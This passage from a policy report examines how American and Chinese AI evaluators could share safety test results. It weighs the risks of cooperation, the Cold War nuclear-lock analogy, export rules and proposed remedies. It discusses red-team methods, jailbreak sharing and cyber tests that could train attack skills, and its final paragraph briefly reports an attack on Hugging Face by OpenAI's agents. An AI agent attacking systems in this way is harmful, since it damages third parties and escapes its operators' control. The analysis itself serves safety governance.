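Participants still have to avoid explaining controlled methods, and they cannot make commitments on behalf of their governments. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued at the same event that official talks matter because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top".

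### Where rivals can cooperate most safely

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to decide which kinds of technical cooperation are worth the danger. They weigh four risks:

- The work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their dangerous abilities.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid.
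- It could give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these to four areas of work and rate verification favorably. Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and the checker need not learn much else. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data center might still notice how its security works, and a rival that helped build the checking tools could hide a way to cheat. Developing the tools in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, would reduce that danger.

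Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also easier to exchange because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The main risk is political, since governments and companies have often used standards bodies to help their own industries.

They rate evaluation as more challenging, partly because it can reveal elicitation techniques. They rate infrastructure as more challenging too, since a shared computer cluster could be used to train dangerous models as well as to test safe ones. General testing software, however, carries little risk.

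Much of a useful exchange of results falls outside the most difficult area. A shared format for reporting scores is a protocol, and shared test software is a safer kind of infrastructure. CAISI ran ExploitBench using Inspect, a free testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute that a Chinese laboratory can also download. Verification could also let one side prove that it reported a score accurately without handing over the transcripts.

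Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas by risk and chose not to compare their benefits, so their ranking cannot show whether risky information is worth sharing anyway. For example, sharing a warning about a new biological danger is riskier than jointly studying biased answers, but it could save far more lives.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the main argument for caution, which is that making Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, or make Chinese organizations more willing to use it. For example, a model that reliably follows orders is more useful to an army.

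The commentary's main example is from the Cold War, when the United States shared technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too, so better Soviet locks made both countries safer. American officials later decided against sharing the technology with Pakistan. They feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it trusted the locks, which could have raised the overall risk of war.

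RAND sees a more direct danger in the tests themselves. A test of how well a model can attack computer networks can also help train a model to do so, because a developer can reward the model each time it succeeds. This is a good reason to keep the evaluator's 50 private cyber tasks in California, but not to withhold the 62% score, which contains nothing to train on.

RAND partly accepts the objection that Chinese researchers will discover the same techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. The lead has shrunk since the commentary appeared in January 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily. American testers probably have fewer secrets to protect now, but one good technique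 could also close a larger share of the remaining gap.

The history of the locks is also a reason for more contact. According to RAND, American and Soviet experts could cooperate partly because they had dealt with each other before, while a lack of earlier contact made it harder to cooperate with China and Pakistan. RAND therefore recommends starting now with topics such as risk management and incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from China's experience.

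Former US officials similarly think talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). RAND's warning deals mostly with what flows to China, but a fair assessment also has to count what the United States would learn.

Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues and is one of Bucknall's co-authors, suggests a limit that would address both concerns. The two sides would discuss how to organize a "red team", a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. They would not explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive information, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. The completed example roughly keeps to this limit.

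### When publication does not help

US export rules generally do not cover published information, so publishing is a good way to share scores, methods and ordinary research, but it does not work for some of the most important results.

If an American transcript contains a model's new protocol for producing a listed virus, the evaluator needs a license to send it to even one careful laboratory in Shanghai. Posting the transcript online might take it outside the EAR, but would be much more dangerous than sending it to that laboratory, because terrorist groups could read it too. Posting it could also violate the separate ban on assisting weapons programs.

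Nor does publication get around either country's secrecy laws or China's vulnerability rules.

Some developers already deal with this by producing two versions of their safety information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an xAI policy under which the company may publish a version with sensitive parts removed and give the full version to vetted testers or government agencies. The assessment marked xAI down for saying only that it "may" do so. An American company is unlikely to include a Chinese laboratory among its vetted testers, so the Chinese side would normally get the public version.

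An evaluator can still share a useful warning about a dangerous result. It could tell a laboratory in Shanghai that a model gave expert-level help with one stage of virus production, and that other developers should check their own models for the same ability. The laboratory could then write its own test without seeing the protocol. Even this warning carries a risk, because naming the stage may show a weapon-maker where a model can help. For the most dangerous results, the two sides would need to trust each other enough to send the warning privately, and few American and Chinese testers now do.

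### Proposed remedies

**Agreed summary formats** would be the easiest improvement. CAISI says that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", which makes results hard to compare even within one country. A one-page form could record the model version, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, the margin of error and where any threshold lies. It could also record how much special prompting raised the score, without revealing the prompts. That increase was the most useful fact in the invented example.

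*AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds rules that would suit the form. Participants should agree in advance on what is in scope, who may see each level of detail and how they may use it. The paper prioritizes speed over completeness for warnings. Testers in both countries could adopt such a form without new laws, although neither side could easily tell whether the other had filled it in honestly.

**Safe harbors**, which protect people from liability if they follow set rules, would need more political effort. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes one, modeled on a 2015 American law on sharing cybersecurity threats, that would protect AI developers from antitrust claims when they share safety information in good faith. It might help OpenAI and Anthropic compare jailbreaks, but it would not let either of them send one to Zhipu.

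A safe harbor for exchanges with China would have to come from BIS. It could cover scores, refusal rates and ordinary test set-ups sent to any Chinese tester, including BAAI. BIS would give up very little, since the sender could publish most of this anyway. The safe harbor would mainly reassure lawyers who now advise against lawful exchanges. Chinese laboratories would need assurance from their own government that such results are not work secrets.

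**Prior licenses** suit a planned program better than an emergency. Both governments can approve transfers for several years at a time, so two laboratories could apply once for permission to exchange a defined type of file, such as transcripts of attacks on software flaws that have already been patched. Approval is plausible for an unlisted laboratory, but unlikely for BAAI or for anything about listed pathogens. Either government could also withdraw its approval partway through the program.

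Some proposals call for exchanging much more than test results. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two governments tell each other where their main AI data centers are and how capable their internal models have become. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have them give notice before very large training runs. Both plans are meant to prepare for joint limits on AI, which neither government has accepted.

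Chan's proposal at the Brookings event is easier to carry out. Under what he calls "selective sharing," the two sides would begin with a few incidents of concern, using information that is already public, and add more as they go. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would make a good first case. Officials and testers could compare what each side would have wanted to know in the first hour and base the incident form on the answers.
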